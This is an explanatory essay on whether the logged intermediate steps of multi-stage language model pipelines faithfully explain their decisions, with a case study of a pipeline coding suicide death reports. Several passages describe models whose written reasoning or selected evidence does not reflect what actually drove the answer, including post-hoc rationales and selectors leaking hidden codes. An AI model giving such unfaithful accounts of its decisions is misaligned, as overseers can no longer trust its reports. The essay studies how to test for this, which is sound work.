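# Whether the intermediate steps of multi-stage language model pipelines explain their decisions

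## Pipelines, intermediate outputs and what counts as an explanation

A multi-stage language model pipeline reaches a decision in several steps, with a language model carrying out some or all of them. The output of each step becomes the input of the next. Developers build such pipelines to check factual claims, grade students' answers and pull coded facts out of long reports. An *intermediate output* is anything a stage produces before the final decision, such as a passage picked out of a file, a label, a filled-in checklist or a paragraph of reasoning. People can read these outputs, and developers often offer them as the explanation of the decision. *PARM* (2026), a paper on reward models for pipelines, lists better interpretability among the gains from splitting up a task.

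Being able to read an intermediate step does not show that it explains the decision. The decision may have depended on that step, or the step may have been recorded without affecting the decision.

### Calls, prompts and the reasons for splitting a task

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, the *prompt*, and produces words likely to follow it. A prompt usually contains an instruction and the material to work on, sometimes with a few worked examples. One run of the model on one prompt is a *call*. In each call the model can draw only on the prompt and its *parametric memory*, which is what it retains from training. Nothing carries over from an earlier call unless the surrounding program copies it into the new prompt.

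In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai (2021) gave an early account of linking model calls, which they named chaining. One of their tasks was to turn blunt feedback on a colleague's presentation into a friendly paragraph with suggestions for each of three problems. A single call produced an impersonal paragraph that lacked concrete suggestions for all three. The result was noticeably better when they called the same model three times, first to list the problems, then to propose suggestions for each, and finally to write the paragraph.

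Developers usually split a task across several model calls to make each call easier. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* describes this as trading speed for accuracy, and adds that code can check the work between steps. Some tasks also require more context or reasoning than one call can handle, according to Amazon Web Services' *Workflow for prompt chaining*.

Splitting a task into stages also has drawbacks. An early error can carry through to later stages, and information gets lost between stages. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this information loss on mathematics problems with 21 open models. In their worst case, a four-stage pipeline solved 15.0% of the problems when each later stage received only the previous stage's output, and 55.5% when every stage also received the original problem. The same model solved 79.5%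 in a single call. Anthropic advises that one well-prepared call is enough for many applications.

### A file of letters

Suppose a housing office wants to know whether a tenant gave written notice before leaving a flat. The file holds several letters from the tenant, the letting agent's note of a phone call, a repair invoice, and a cover sheet on which a clerk has typed "Status: notice received". The office runs the file through three stages.

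The first stage is *retrieval*, which selects the parts of a larger body of text that bear on a question. A search program can do this by matching words, and a language model can do it by copying out sentences. When a model then answers from the selected text, developers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The middle stage gives each passage a *relevance label*, which marks whether it bears on the question, and passes on only the passages labeled relevant. The last stage writes a *chain-of-thought*, which is reasoning written before the answer, and then decides. Its prompt contains the passages labeled relevant and also the cover sheet.

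A person who opened the log afterwards would find something like this:

| Stage | What the prompt contained | What the stage produced |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The question; the letters, phone note and invoice | Phone note, 14 March: "Tenant rang, moving out in May." Letter, 3 April: "I give notice that I will leave the flat on 31 May." |
| Relevance check | The question; one passage at a time | Phone note: not relevant. Letter: relevant. |
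| Decision | The question; the letter; the cover sheet | "The letter of 3 April gives a leaving date and is in writing. Written notice: yes." |

The pipeline in *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) retrieves sentences from death investigation reports, verifies their relevance and then makes a decision. The paper calls the intermediate outputs explanations.

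### Five things "interpretable" can mean

Someone who calls the housing office's pipeline interpretable may mean only that a person can inspect its steps. In that sense the pipeline is interpretable by construction, because it logs its steps in plain English.

A stronger claim is that the steps are correct, meaning that the letter of 3 April is written notice and the phone note is not. Someone who knows the rules on tenancies can check this from the file without knowing anything about the model.

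The steps may also be *plausible*, meaning that people find them convincing or that they match the reasons a human would have given. A housing officer who read the log above would probably accept it without checking it further.

An explanation is *faithful* when it reflects what the decision depended on. For the tenant's file, the question is whether the decision stage produced a yes because of the letter.

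Finally, the steps may be useful. With the log, the officer might catch more wrong decisions or get through files faster. Sun's (2026) Copenhagen doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, likewise treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate dimensions of quality. An explanation can do well on one and badly on another.

### Why a convincing account settles nothing

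*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard distinction between plausibility and faithfulness in natural language processing (NLP). Plausibility is how convincing an interpretation is to humans, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that confusing the two is dangerous. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation gives the model's real grounds. An explanation that is persuasive but unfaithful may be the worst case.

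The distinction rules out many of the obvious tests for faithfulness. Human ratings cannot establish it, because anyone who could judge whether an explanation was true to the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. Comparison with human-written reference answers also fails, because those answers record what the model should have relied on, and an explanation has to account for wrong decisions as well as right ones.

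The rule against using people's performance as evidence is less obvious, and Jacovi and Goldberg defend it with a hypothetical system that highlights parts of the input as supposed reasons for its answers. It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve. The highlights are useful but unfaithful, because they have nothing to do with how the model decided.

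Jacovi and Goldberg also warned against trusting a design just because its makers call it inherently interpretable, since that claim needs checking too. Their warning applies well to pipelines. In the *AI Chains* study, 20 participants rated the statement "The system is transparent about how it arrives at its final result" on a seven-point scale. Chaining averaged 5.4, higher than the average for an ordinary text box running the same model. These ratings are good evidence of how transparent the system seemed to users, but they cannot establish that the intermediate results produced the final text. Participants could also edit an intermediate result and rerun the later steps, which comes much closer to testing that.

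### The intervention

The basic test of faithfulness is an *intervention*, which changes one intermediate output, holds the rest fixed, and reruns the later stages to see whether the decision changes. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to checklists and similar structures, and explains why weaker tests are not enough. A step and a decision can agree perfectly even when the model reaches the decision by a shortcut from the original input, so agreement alone is no evidence that the decision relies on the step.

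In the tenant's file, the experimenter replaces the letter's sentence with one about a dripping tap, leaves the question and the cover sheet unchanged, and runs the decision stage again. If the answer changes to no, the decision depended on the letter. If it stays yes, either the status line was enough by itself or the model guessed. In that case the letter is an unfaithful explanation because the decision did not need it, even though it was correctly retrieved and labelled and any officer would have accepted it as the reason. The cover sheet made this possible by providing a *bypass*, a route to the decision around the intermediate output. A *bottleneck*, in which the last stage receives the intermediate output and none of the original input, would have removed that route.

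A second file is identical except that its status line is blank. This time the relevance stage wrongly marks the letter as not relevant, so the decision stage doesn't receive it and answers no. Correcting that label and rerunning the last stage changes the answer to yes. The label is therefore a faithful explanation of the decision, even though both were wrong. It is also useful, because it shows the office what to fix. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about explanations that models write for their own predictions: an explanation can be faithful when the prediction is wrong, and a convincing one can leave out what caused the prediction.

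Both patterns occur in working systems. In *Listen-to-Reason*, Mousavi, Ravanelli and Subakan (2026) built a pipeline that answers questions about sound recordings. Small classifiers describe the recording in written labels, and a language model that never receives the audio answers from those labels and a transcript. In one case the classifiers labeled a waterfall "Rain", and the model followed the label to a wrong answer. To test how general this dependence was, the team took questions about a single attribute of a recording and edited only the label for that attribute. Substituting a label that matched a wrong option overturned 78.3% of the correct answers, and substituting the right label repaired 90.9% of the wrong ones. The exception was questions about which language someone was speaking, where substituting a wrong label overturned only 8.0% of the correct answers because the transcript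 still showed the language.

*Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) describes a case at the other extreme, in which a weaker model drafts an answer to a multiple-choice knowledge question and a stronger model then revises it. The final answers improve, but almost all of the gain came from the stronger model solving the question afresh, and the draft's content had almost no effect. A log from such a system could show a correct draft followed by a correct answer even though the draft hardly influenced the answer.

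### Faithfulness in degrees

Jacovi and Goldberg argued that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, as a figure such as 78.3% already does. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and will differ from what the model did on some inputs. Anyone who demands perfect faithfulness can therefore refute every method with a counter-example, and Jacovi and Goldberg thought the field was wasting its effort doing so. They asked instead for measures of when an explanation is faithful enough to be useful, either for a particular model and task or for a particular region of inputs. For example, the housing office might find that its relevance labels govern the decision in nearly all files with a blank status line but in few of the others, and it would then know which logs to rely on.

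They left open how to measure the degree of faithfulness. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes measuring it by how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. If the reasoning about the letter of 3 April is faithful, an officer who has read it should be better at predicting the answer for a similar file in which the tenant only telephoned.

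Interventions also need careful interpretation. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, and that removing a comma can alter a prediction. A single changed decision after an edit may therefore be noise. Before attributing the change to the edit, it is sensible to run the unedited prompt several times and to try an edit that should make no difference. An unchanged decision, in turn, does not show that the model made no use of the step that was removed. If the letter and the status line would each have been enough for a yes, removing either one leaves the answer at yes, and only removing both reveals that the decision depended on them. The unchanged answer shows only that the decision did not need the removed step while everything else stayed in place.

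### The other meaning of "faithfulness"

Software for testing retrieval systems uses the word "faithful" in a different sense from this literature. *Ragas* (2023), which introduced a widely used set of automatic measures, counts an answer as faithful to the retrieved text if the claims in the answer can be inferred from that text. *Grounded* is the better word for an answer that the supplied text supports. In an example from the software's documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the retrieved text describes Einstein as German-born and gives his birth date as 14 March 1879. An answer that says he was born in Germany on 20 March 1879 makes two claims, and the text supports only one, so the score is 0.5.

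The usage has spread. According to the AWS documentation, Amazon's evaluation service has a "Faithfulness" score for how well responses avoid hallucination, or invented content, with respect to the retrieved texts. *ragR* (2026), a package for the statistical language R, follows the same convention. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which the OECD does not vet, gives the formula for groundedness, which compares an answer with a text and does not test what produced the answer. The entry then wrongly describes the result as a measure of whether explanations reflect the true factors behind an output.

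The two meanings of "faithfulness" lead to opposite conclusions about the tenant's file. The letter supports every claim in the decision stage's answer, so the answer would get a full score of 1.0 for faithfulness in the retrieval sense. It would get the same score even if the model had based its decision on the clerk's status line.

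## The claim and its evidence in a pipeline that codes death investigation reports

The National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) is a United States database that links death certificates, coroners' and medical examiners' reports, and police reports on violent deaths. Trained abstractors read the free-text notes on each death and record the circumstances that preceded it, such as trouble with money, housing, work or health. Public health researchers call these circumstances social determinants of health. The coding takes a lot of staff time, and researchers have tried using language models for some of it.

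Wang and colleagues built their three-stage pipeline for the 267,804 suicide cases in this database from 2003 to 2019. They released a preprint in August 2025, and *Communications Medicine* published the paper on 29 September. The pipeline is a good test case because Wang and colleagues explicitly claim that its intermediate outputs explain its decisions, and they offer measurements as evidence.

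### What each stage does

The pipeline handles one report and one circumstance at a time. The retrieval stage extracts sentences that seem to bear on the circumstance, and the relevance stage checks whether they do. The last stage uses the verified sentences to decide whether the circumstance occurred within the two weeks before the death. This question is narrower than the earlier ones because a sentence can concern a problem at work without indicating when it arose.

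The main version uses GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, with instructions and no further training. For the relevance stage, Wang and colleagues also tried FLAN-T5-base, a much smaller model that they fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of that one task.

The paper claims that the selected sentences "serve as explicit intermediate explanations for each prediction" and that the design reveals how the model reasons through the evidence before it decides. The second claim is about faithfulness, and how far the pipeline's structure supports it depends on what the last prompt contains besides those sentences.

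Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no standard definition of explainability, that researchers often use proxies such as readable intermediate outputs, and that it remains debatable whether those proxies are true explanations. Their own evaluation still uses readable intermediate outputs as a proxy for explainability.

### Agreement with human annotators

To measure the quality of the explanations, Wang and colleagues had annotators judge which sentences were relevant in 160 reports, which produced a reference set of 655 sentences. They report close agreement between the annotators, with a Cohen's kappa of 91.8%, a statistic that discounts matches expected by chance.

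Against this reference, the sentences from the retrieval stage were 59.3% accurate, and accuracy rose to 73.1% after the relevance check. Both figures are averages over 16 circumstances, and the gain varied by circumstance. Accuracy rose from 77.3% to 94.1% for eviction or loss of a home but stayed at 68.4% for job problems. The figures for individual circumstances are rough because each is based on about 41 reference sentences.

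FLAN-T5-base did worse than GPT-3.5-turbo before fine-tuning, scoring 55.8%, but much better than it afterward, scoring 86.6%. Although the fine-tuned model is the most accurate relevance check, Wang and colleagues list its explainability as a limitation because it returns only a verdict, while GPT-3.5-turbo can also give reasons. But GPT-3.5-turbo is more explainable only if the reasons it writes are the reasons for its verdict, which Wang and colleagues did not test.

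The rise to 73.1% is good evidence that the relevance stage works. An abstractor who wants to check a code needs the right sentences from the report, and this stage makes the pipeline more likely to supply them. But the figure is very weak evidence about the decision. It compares the sentences the pipeline selected with those the annotators selected and doesn't take the final answer into account, so Wang and colleagues could have obtained the same 73.1% with the last stage switched off.

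In the tenant's file, if a yes was based on the phone note and the log faithfully recorded that, the score would still fall because annotators would reject the note. A log that cited the letter would raise the score even if the yes had come from the clerk's status line.

| | The decision depended on the sentence | The decision did not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators accept the sentence | Faithful; raises the score | Unfaithful; raises the score |
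| Annotators reject the sentence | Faithful; lowers the score | Unfaithful; lowers the score |

The score distinguishes the rows of this table but not the columns, which differ in faithfulness. It could therefore be 73.1% whether every decision depends on its sentences or none does.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026), a position paper, makes the same distinction for written reasons. It argues that a model that produces plausible reasons deserves credit for producing them, but that crediting it with explaining the decision requires evidence about where the decision came from. Wang and colleagues have no such evidence because they ran no interventions, such as replacing a retrieved sentence or reversing a relevance verdict to see whether the final answer changed. They had the data to do so, since for most circumstances their test set contained 600 reports with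 known codes.

### How accurate the decisions were

Wang and colleagues also used F1 to compare the pipeline's decisions with those of other systems. F1 combines precision (the share of yes answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases that the system finds). One of the other systems was BioBERT, an older language model for biomedical text, fine-tuned on NVDRS reports. The rest used a single call to GPT-3.5-turbo, which either answered directly or wrote a chain-of-thought first.

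The pipeline's F1 averaged 0.77 on ten infrequent circumstances and 0.76 on eight frequent ones. It led every rival in both groups:

| Compared with | Lead on infrequent circumstances (points) | Lead on frequent circumstances (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BioBERT | 17.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, direct answer | 4.8 | 7.4 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, chain-of-thought | 8.8 | 4.1 |

The pipeline did less well against DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Because DeepSeek-R1 was costly to run, Wang and colleagues compared the two on a subset of 924 cases covering 16 circumstances, one of which had only four cases. DeepSeek-R1 had the highest precision of all the systems on 14 circumstances, while the pipeline matched or exceeded DeepSeek-R1's recall on 11. DeepSeek-R1 had a higher F1 score than the pipeline on 10.

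Averaging the detailed scores for this subset gives the pipeline a mean F1 of 0.67, compared with 0.73 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.73 for GPT-3.5-turbo answering directly in one call. The pipeline therefore clearly beat the single call in the larger test but not in the smaller one. The scoring may be part of the reason. F1 appears to average over yes and no answers in the larger test, but it covers only yes answers in the smaller one, which favors a model that says yes too often. Wang and colleagues also warn that differences between the two evaluation sets affect the comparison.

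Even a secure lead for the pipeline would be little evidence that its intermediate steps explain its decisions. It would show that splitting the task helped on average, perhaps because the last call had less text to process or because each prompt covered less of the task, but not which sentence decided a particular case.

The human codes used as the standard are uncertain. Wang, Zhou and colleagues note in *Uncovering Misattributed Suicide Causes through Annotation Inconsistency Detection in Death Investigation Notes* (2024) that a second annotator verified only 5% of the incidents in the database. They trained classifiers to flag suspicious codes and had two people re-examine 159 flagged codes for family relationship crises in Ohio. Of these, 89 were wrong, 87 of them because the original coder had missed a crisis described in the notes. In such a case, a pipeline that finds the right sentence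 and correctly answers yes is marked wrong.

Newer models have also weakened the case for splitting this task into stages. In *Comparing LLM and Fine-Tuned Model Performance on NVDRS Circumstance Extraction*, Martin, Feng and Peng (2026) used a single prompt to have the model quote the relevant text and then give a code. Their best setup with GPT-5.2 reached an average F1 of 0.893 over 25 circumstances, compared with 0.800 for a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an older model. This result is not directly comparable with the pipeline's because they excluded variables that depend on timing. They scored the codes but not the quotations, so whether the quotations explain the codes remains an open question, as it does for the pipeline.

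In their experiment, GPT-5.2 coded the same reports with two prompts, one giving only the name of the circumstance and the other adding the rules from the official coding manual. The rules raised F1 from 0.309 to 0.812 for one circumstance with a counterintuitive definition, but lowered it from 0.784 to 0.675 for another. Since the reports were the same, many decisions must have depended on the wording of the instructions. Even an accurate list of retrieved sentences omits that part of the explanation.

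### The user study

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the pipeline helps people code. Six experts coded four circumstances in 28 reports on their own, then coded the same reports again at least 24 hours later with the pipeline's help.

The experts' accuracy was 81.55% without assistance and 83.33% with it. If each of the six experts gave one scored answer per report for 28 reports, those percentages match 137 and 140 correct answers out of 168, an improvement of three answers. The time saving was more substantial, averaging 62.39 seconds per incident. In a questionnaire afterwards, the experts reported less effort and more satisfaction with assistance, and all of them preferred to work with it.

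The order of the sessions makes even the time saving hard to interpret. Everyone worked unaided first, so they had already read the reports and practised the task before the assisted session. People generally read a document faster the second time. Wang and colleagues recognise this, call the findings exploratory, and recommend a study in which one group gets assistance while another codes the reports twice without it.

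A separate control group would account for practice, but it would not show what the explanations themselves contributed. The study compared only assistance with no assistance. No condition showed the experts the pipeline's answer alone, so it is unclear whether they benefited from the sentences or from having any suggestion at all. Even a real benefit would not make the sentences faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg's punctuation example showed.

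The journal version adds a summary for lay readers that describes the system as better than other advanced models at "explaining its decisions". The experiments do not support that comparison, because Wang and colleagues scored the sentences from their own pipeline before and after the relevance check but did not score the rival systems' explanations.

### The same claim for other pipelines

Pehlke and Jansen (2025), in *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI*, similarly claim that their planning tool yields "traceable intermediates rather than opaque outputs". The part they evaluated follows Vester's Sensitivity Model, a method for working out which factors drive a complicated system. Model calls in the roles of different stakeholders propose factors, and another call merges the duplicates. A model then scores how strongly each factor affects each of the others, from 0 to 3, and labels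 each effect as an increase or a decrease.

The scores form a matrix, and ordinary code takes over. For each factor the code adds up the strengths in its row, which gives its influence on the other factors, and those in its column, which gives their influence on it. It then compares both sums with the averages for all factors:

| | Influence received: average or below | Influence received: above average |
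|---|---|---|
| **Influence exerted: above average** | Active | Critical |
| **Influence exerted: average or below** | Buffering | Reactive |

At the end a model reads the results and writes a recommendation.

The middle step of this pipeline is faithful because the code computes the roles from the matrix alone. The recommendation may not be, because the model that writes it receives the user's original description of the problem along with the matrix, the roles and the feedback loops. A capable model could give sensible advice from that description alone. Pehlke and Jansen tell the model to ground its claims in the computed results, but the instruction is not evidence that the model followed it.

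They claim to show the reasoning at a larger scale than the model's internal computations, including why the system selected one path over another, but say they do not aim to make the computations themselves transparent. To test the pipeline, they ran it 100 times with GPT-5 on a problem about transporting clothes from Shanghai to the Nordic countries and compared the results with a human study of the same case. On average, a run reproduced 55.5% of the 26 factors in the human study, and where a factor matched, its role agreed with the one in the human study 56.6% of the time. A second model from the GPT-5 family gave the runs an average grade of 92.97 out of 100 and a reconstruction of the human study 93.

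All of this evidence measures how closely the pipeline's output resembles expert work. Pehlke and Jansen could also have used the 100 runs to check roughly whether the recommendations varied with the matrices, because the intermediate results differed a good deal between runs. The share of human factors reproduced, for example, ranged from 23.1% to 80.8%. They did not report such a comparison, nor did they edit a matrix and rerun the last step.

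*From Documents to Spans* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write out passages of a patient's record before assigning diagnosis codes. It assesses explainability by comparing these passages with ones that human coders had marked. Nearly all the passages (98.9%) appeared word for word in the record, and 74.5% overlapped with a human selection. The first figure shows that the model rarely invents quotations, which is useful to a coder checking the result. Neither figure measures whether changing a passage changes the code.

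The habit persists even among researchers who know the distinction. In *EduMod-LLM*, Mittal, Khare and colleagues (2025) cite Jacovi and Goldberg and say that their work on a pipeline for answering students' questions focuses on faithfulness and plausibility. They measured how often the pipeline chose the right source to search, how often it found the right document, and how teaching assistants or a model imitating them rated the answers. These results help a developer find the weak component, but they measure correctness and quality.

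Mousavi and colleagues, who edited the labels in their sound pipeline, also ran a simpler control that would suit any of these systems. They gave the answering model only the question and answer options, without the labels describing the recording. On a benchmark covering animal sounds and speakers' gender, language and emotion, the model scored 32.6% without the labels and 74.7% with them. On a broader benchmark of mixed recordings, the labels were also there to read but made little difference to accuracy, which rose from 37.8% to 40.3%.

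## What the final stage is allowed to see

How far an intermediate output can explain a decision depends first on what else is in the last prompt. In the tenant example, the original input (X) is the whole file, the intermediate output (M) is the letter that passed the relevance check, and the decision (Y) is the yes or no.

### Three arrangements

In a bottleneck, an earlier stage computes M from X, and the last stage, f, receives nothing else about the case:

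Y = f(M)

M is all the case material the last stage had, so two files that yield the same M get the same decision, apart from random variation between runs. A sentence that an earlier stage dropped cannot have directly influenced the last stage. M does not explain why the earlier stage chose this material or what the last stage did with it.

In an open arrangement, the last stage receives both:

Y = f(X, M)

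Here the last stage may rely on M, use part of it or bypass it, and the log looks the same in every case. When the last stage cites only some of M, the citations may not show which parts it used. *ProvenAI* (2026), a system for tracing evidence in question answering, addresses the case of a model that receives ten passages and cites two, although the other eight may also have shaped the answer. It estimates each document's influence by removing documents one at a time.

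Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for bypass inside the model. They ran models with and without written reasoning, then copied internal states from the run without reasoning into the run with it, at the positions of the reasoning text. If the model was using that text, the probability of the reference answer should drop. They compared this drop, D, with the drop C from the same operation at random other positions:

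score = (D − C) / (D + C), with negative values set to 0

On a small set of questions, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a model trained specifically to reason, averaged 0.082 across its layers. The general-purpose phi-4, nearly four times as large, averaged 0.0065, and Qwen3-4B scored zero. These scores are hard to interpret because a model can process its reasoning in an early layer and carry the result to other positions, where the test misses it. A low score may therefore reflect bypass but does not prove it.

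Theory rules out bypass for some tasks. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) concerns problems that require so many consecutive steps that a transformer, the design behind most language models, cannot solve them without writing the steps down. It proves that, for the most serial of these problems, replacing the reasoning with text that ignores its content cuts accuracy to the level the model could reach without any reasoning, regardless of training. Having the original input in the prompt doesn't help if the model can't get from it to the answer in one step. Deciding whether a letter gives notice is hardly such a task, so the theorem doesn't rule out bypass in the housing office's pipeline.

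The third arrangement is an explanation written after the decision:

Y = f(X), then M = h(X, Y)

If the explanation M is written after the decision Y, editing M cannot change Y. M may still be accurate, but testing that requires changing the input X and checking whether Y changes as M implies.

The order of the text does not show whether the reasoning came before the decision, because part of a chain-of-thought can be an explanation of a decision already made, even though it appears before the answer. *MicroLens* (2026), a tool for reading a model's internal states, gives an example in which Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, was asked to think step by step about a question whose answer was Canberra. "Canberra" already ranked first among the words readable at the question mark, before the model had written any reasoning. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment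 Boundary* that a reasoning model's answer is often fixed well before its reasoning ends, and that the later steps leave the answer's probability unchanged.

### The bottleneck in the death investigation pipeline

The prompts that Wang and colleagues published show that their pipeline has a bottleneck. The retrieval prompt contains the whole report and the definition of one circumstance. The relevance prompt contains a single sentence and the same definition. The final prompt contains the verified sentences, the definition and the question about timing, but not the report.

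This supports part of their claim, because the last call could use only those sentences, the definition and the model's parametric memory. The chain-of-thought alternative in the same study has the model take similar steps, checking whether the report mentions the circumstance and then whether the timing fits, but that arrangement is open because the whole report stays in the prompt.

The bottleneck can also reduce accuracy. If an earlier stage does not pass on the sentence that dates a job loss, the last stage cannot determine the timing.

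A more serious problem for the explanation is that the retrieval prompt names the circumstance the last stage will decide on. With that name and the whole report, the retrieval call has nearly everything it needs to make the decision itself. For some circumstances, passing on any sentence at all is also a strong hint, since a report is unlikely to discuss eviction unless someone faced it.

### A sentence that works as a signal

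Suppose the housing office removes the cover sheet, so its last stage receives only what the retriever passes on. Suppose also that the retriever computes a yes or no from the whole file, by a rule nobody has examined. It passes on a sentence about moving out when its answer is yes, and nothing when it is no. The last stage answers yes whenever it receives any text.

The pipeline has a strict bottleneck, and its log looks excellent, with a relevant sentence beside every yes. Now suppose the office has 100 such files, 40 of them with a sentence and a yes, and runs four interventions on the last stage:

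| Change to what the last stage receives | Files tested | Decisions that change |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the sentence | 40 | 40 |
| Replace it with "The kitchen tap is dripping." | 40 | 0 |
| Replace it with "I have decided to stay." | 40 | 0 |
| Insert "The kitchen tap is dripping." where nothing had arrived | 60 | 60 |

A team that ran only the deletion test would report a perfect result. The replacements show that the decision depended on whether a sentence arrived and not at all on its content. A bypass cannot explain this, because the cover sheet had been removed. The retriever's answer reached the last stage as leakage through M itself.

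Wang and colleagues' pipeline may not behave this way. Its last prompt is a question about timing, and a competent model would look for the answer in the sentences. But the bottleneck alone does not rule out this behavior.

### Selecting first and predicting second

The bottleneck as a source of explanations has a longer history than language model pipelines. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained one network to pick words from a review and a second to predict the ratings from those words alone. For a beer with five stars for its look, the selected words might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Nobody told the networks which words to pick. Training minimized a cost with three parts:

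cost = squared prediction error + λ₁ × (words selected) + λ₂ × (switches between selected and unselected words)

The last two terms, weighted by λ₁ and λ₂, keep the selection short and in connected phrases. For appearance, 96.3% of the selected words came from sentences that annotators had marked as about appearance, compared with 80.6% for a method based on attention weights. This agreement with annotators measures plausibility. The loss function does not prevent the two networks from developing a private code, since it scores a correct rating the same however the second network reached it.

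Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, trained the models separately. In their system, FRESH, one model learns the task from the full text and supplies importance scores for the words. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring 10 to 30% of the text, and an independent classifier learns the task from those extracts only. On film reviews, the best versions scored an F1 of 0.94, compared with 0.95 using the full text. The gap was larger on single sentences from reviews, where they scored 0.81, compared with 0.90.

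Jain and colleagues call the extracts faithful by construction because the classifier had no other text. But they concede that the approach "cannot readily say why this specific rationale was selected in the first place". This matters because the model that scores the words has the full text and has learned to predict the answer. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still draws a stronger conclusion from this kind of design. It describes Lei and colleagues' classifier as using only the selected words, "thus ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification".

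Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for leakage in these models. They gave a separate classifier only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, without the words, and had it predict the model's decision. On IMDB film reviews, where guessing gets 50%, the classifier scored 69.1% for Lei and colleagues' method and 54.2% for FRESH. FRESH leaked less on four of the five datasets where both figures exist, which fits the idea that joint training encourages private codes. The results show that the second network could have used the pattern, but Jacovi and Goldberg note that it need not have done so.

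They call an explanation a "Trojan explanation" if it carries information in a way its reader would not expect. One of their examples is a default class, which an explanation can signal by giving no evidence for any other answer, much as the leaking retriever signalled "no" by returning nothing.

The replacement test catches that fault but misses the "dominant selector", another fault that Jacovi and Goldberg describe. In an invented example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting but is disappointed by its length. The selecting stage has learned to associate the word "Iran" with bad reviews, so it settles on a negative rating and passes on the word "disappointed", from which the second stage predicts that rating. Replacing "disappointed" with "delighted" would flip the decision, so the word passes the test. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" in the original review would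 also make the rating positive, although "Iran" never appeared in the explanation. Finding this fault requires editing the parts of X that are not in M and rerunning the whole pipeline.

*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) shows how easily such a system can seem to explain its decisions without doing so. In the first construction, a hidden classifier reads the whole text and passes on the first word if its verdict is positive, or the first two words if it is negative. A second classifier can learn this code and match the hidden one's accuracy. To disguise the scheme, the selector can instead pass on the three most positive words for a positive verdict, or the three most negative for a negative one. People would find that explanation reasonable, but it reveals no more about how the hidden classifier reached its verdict than the first scheme does.

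They also tested two trained models by replacing single words with near-synonyms. Even when the prediction stayed the same, the selected words changed in 33.5% of cases for one model and 22.6% for the other. After seeing ten examples of the model's behavior, graduate students who knew machine learning tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, close to chance. The study is small, but it suggests that people who can read every selected word may still have little idea why the model selected it.

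### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of named properties, then predicts the answer from them. A model that identifies birds might predict wing color and beak shape before the species. Koh and colleagues introduced the design under that name in 2020. It is meant to let a person who spots a wrong property correct it and get a new answer.

Researchers soon found leakage here too. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that is meant to predict whether a person is male and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young". The concept can still label youth accurately, but the model passes it on as a number, and small differences in that number can carry information about something other than youth.

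*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) attributes leakage both to this kind of extra encoding and to predictions that exploit irrelevant concepts, and cites work by Mahinpei and colleagues from 2021 for each. It measures leakage as surplus accuracy:

leakage = accuracy with predicted concepts − best possible accuracy with the true concepts

When the difference is negative, the measure is zero. A positive value means that the predicted concepts gave the last stage more information than the true ones could have. Replacing a predicted concept with its true value to correct the model also removes this extra information, so a correct edit can make the answer worse.

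In a pipeline, this counts in favor of plain labels over scores. Suppose the relevance stage scores passages, giving 0.97 in files where it would decide yes and 0.91 in files where it would decide no. A reader would take both scores to mean "relevant", but the last stage could learn to infer the decision from the difference. Using only the label "relevant" removes that difference. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes models with such yes-or-no concepts as imposing an improvised limit on information. The limit is partial because a set of labels can still encode the decision, as can the pattern of selected words.

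Language models have made concepts easier to produce. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an earlier system in which GPT-4 labels a text for each concept and a linear formula predicts the answer from the labels. Anyone can read the formula's weights, so the last step is transparent, unlike a language model call. The repeated GPT-4 calls limited that system to about 250 texts. More recent designs find concepts automatically or, as in *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026), place concept stages at several layers inside the model.

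### What the last stage already knows

The final model's parametric memory leaves a second gap in a bottleneck. If W is what that model retained from training, the bottleneck is Y = f(M, W) rather than Y = f(M), and no prompt can remove W.

*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) reports a case with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta. When a passage had been altered to support the answer "Catalan", the model gave that answer, even though it noted the conflict with its own knowledge. When the key evidence was missing, it answered "Spanish", which the unaltered passage supports, instead of declining to answer. Replacing the evidence in the unaltered passage would therefore change the answer, but deleting it would not. The leaking retriever shows the opposite pattern, so a tester needs both interventions to tell the two faults apart.

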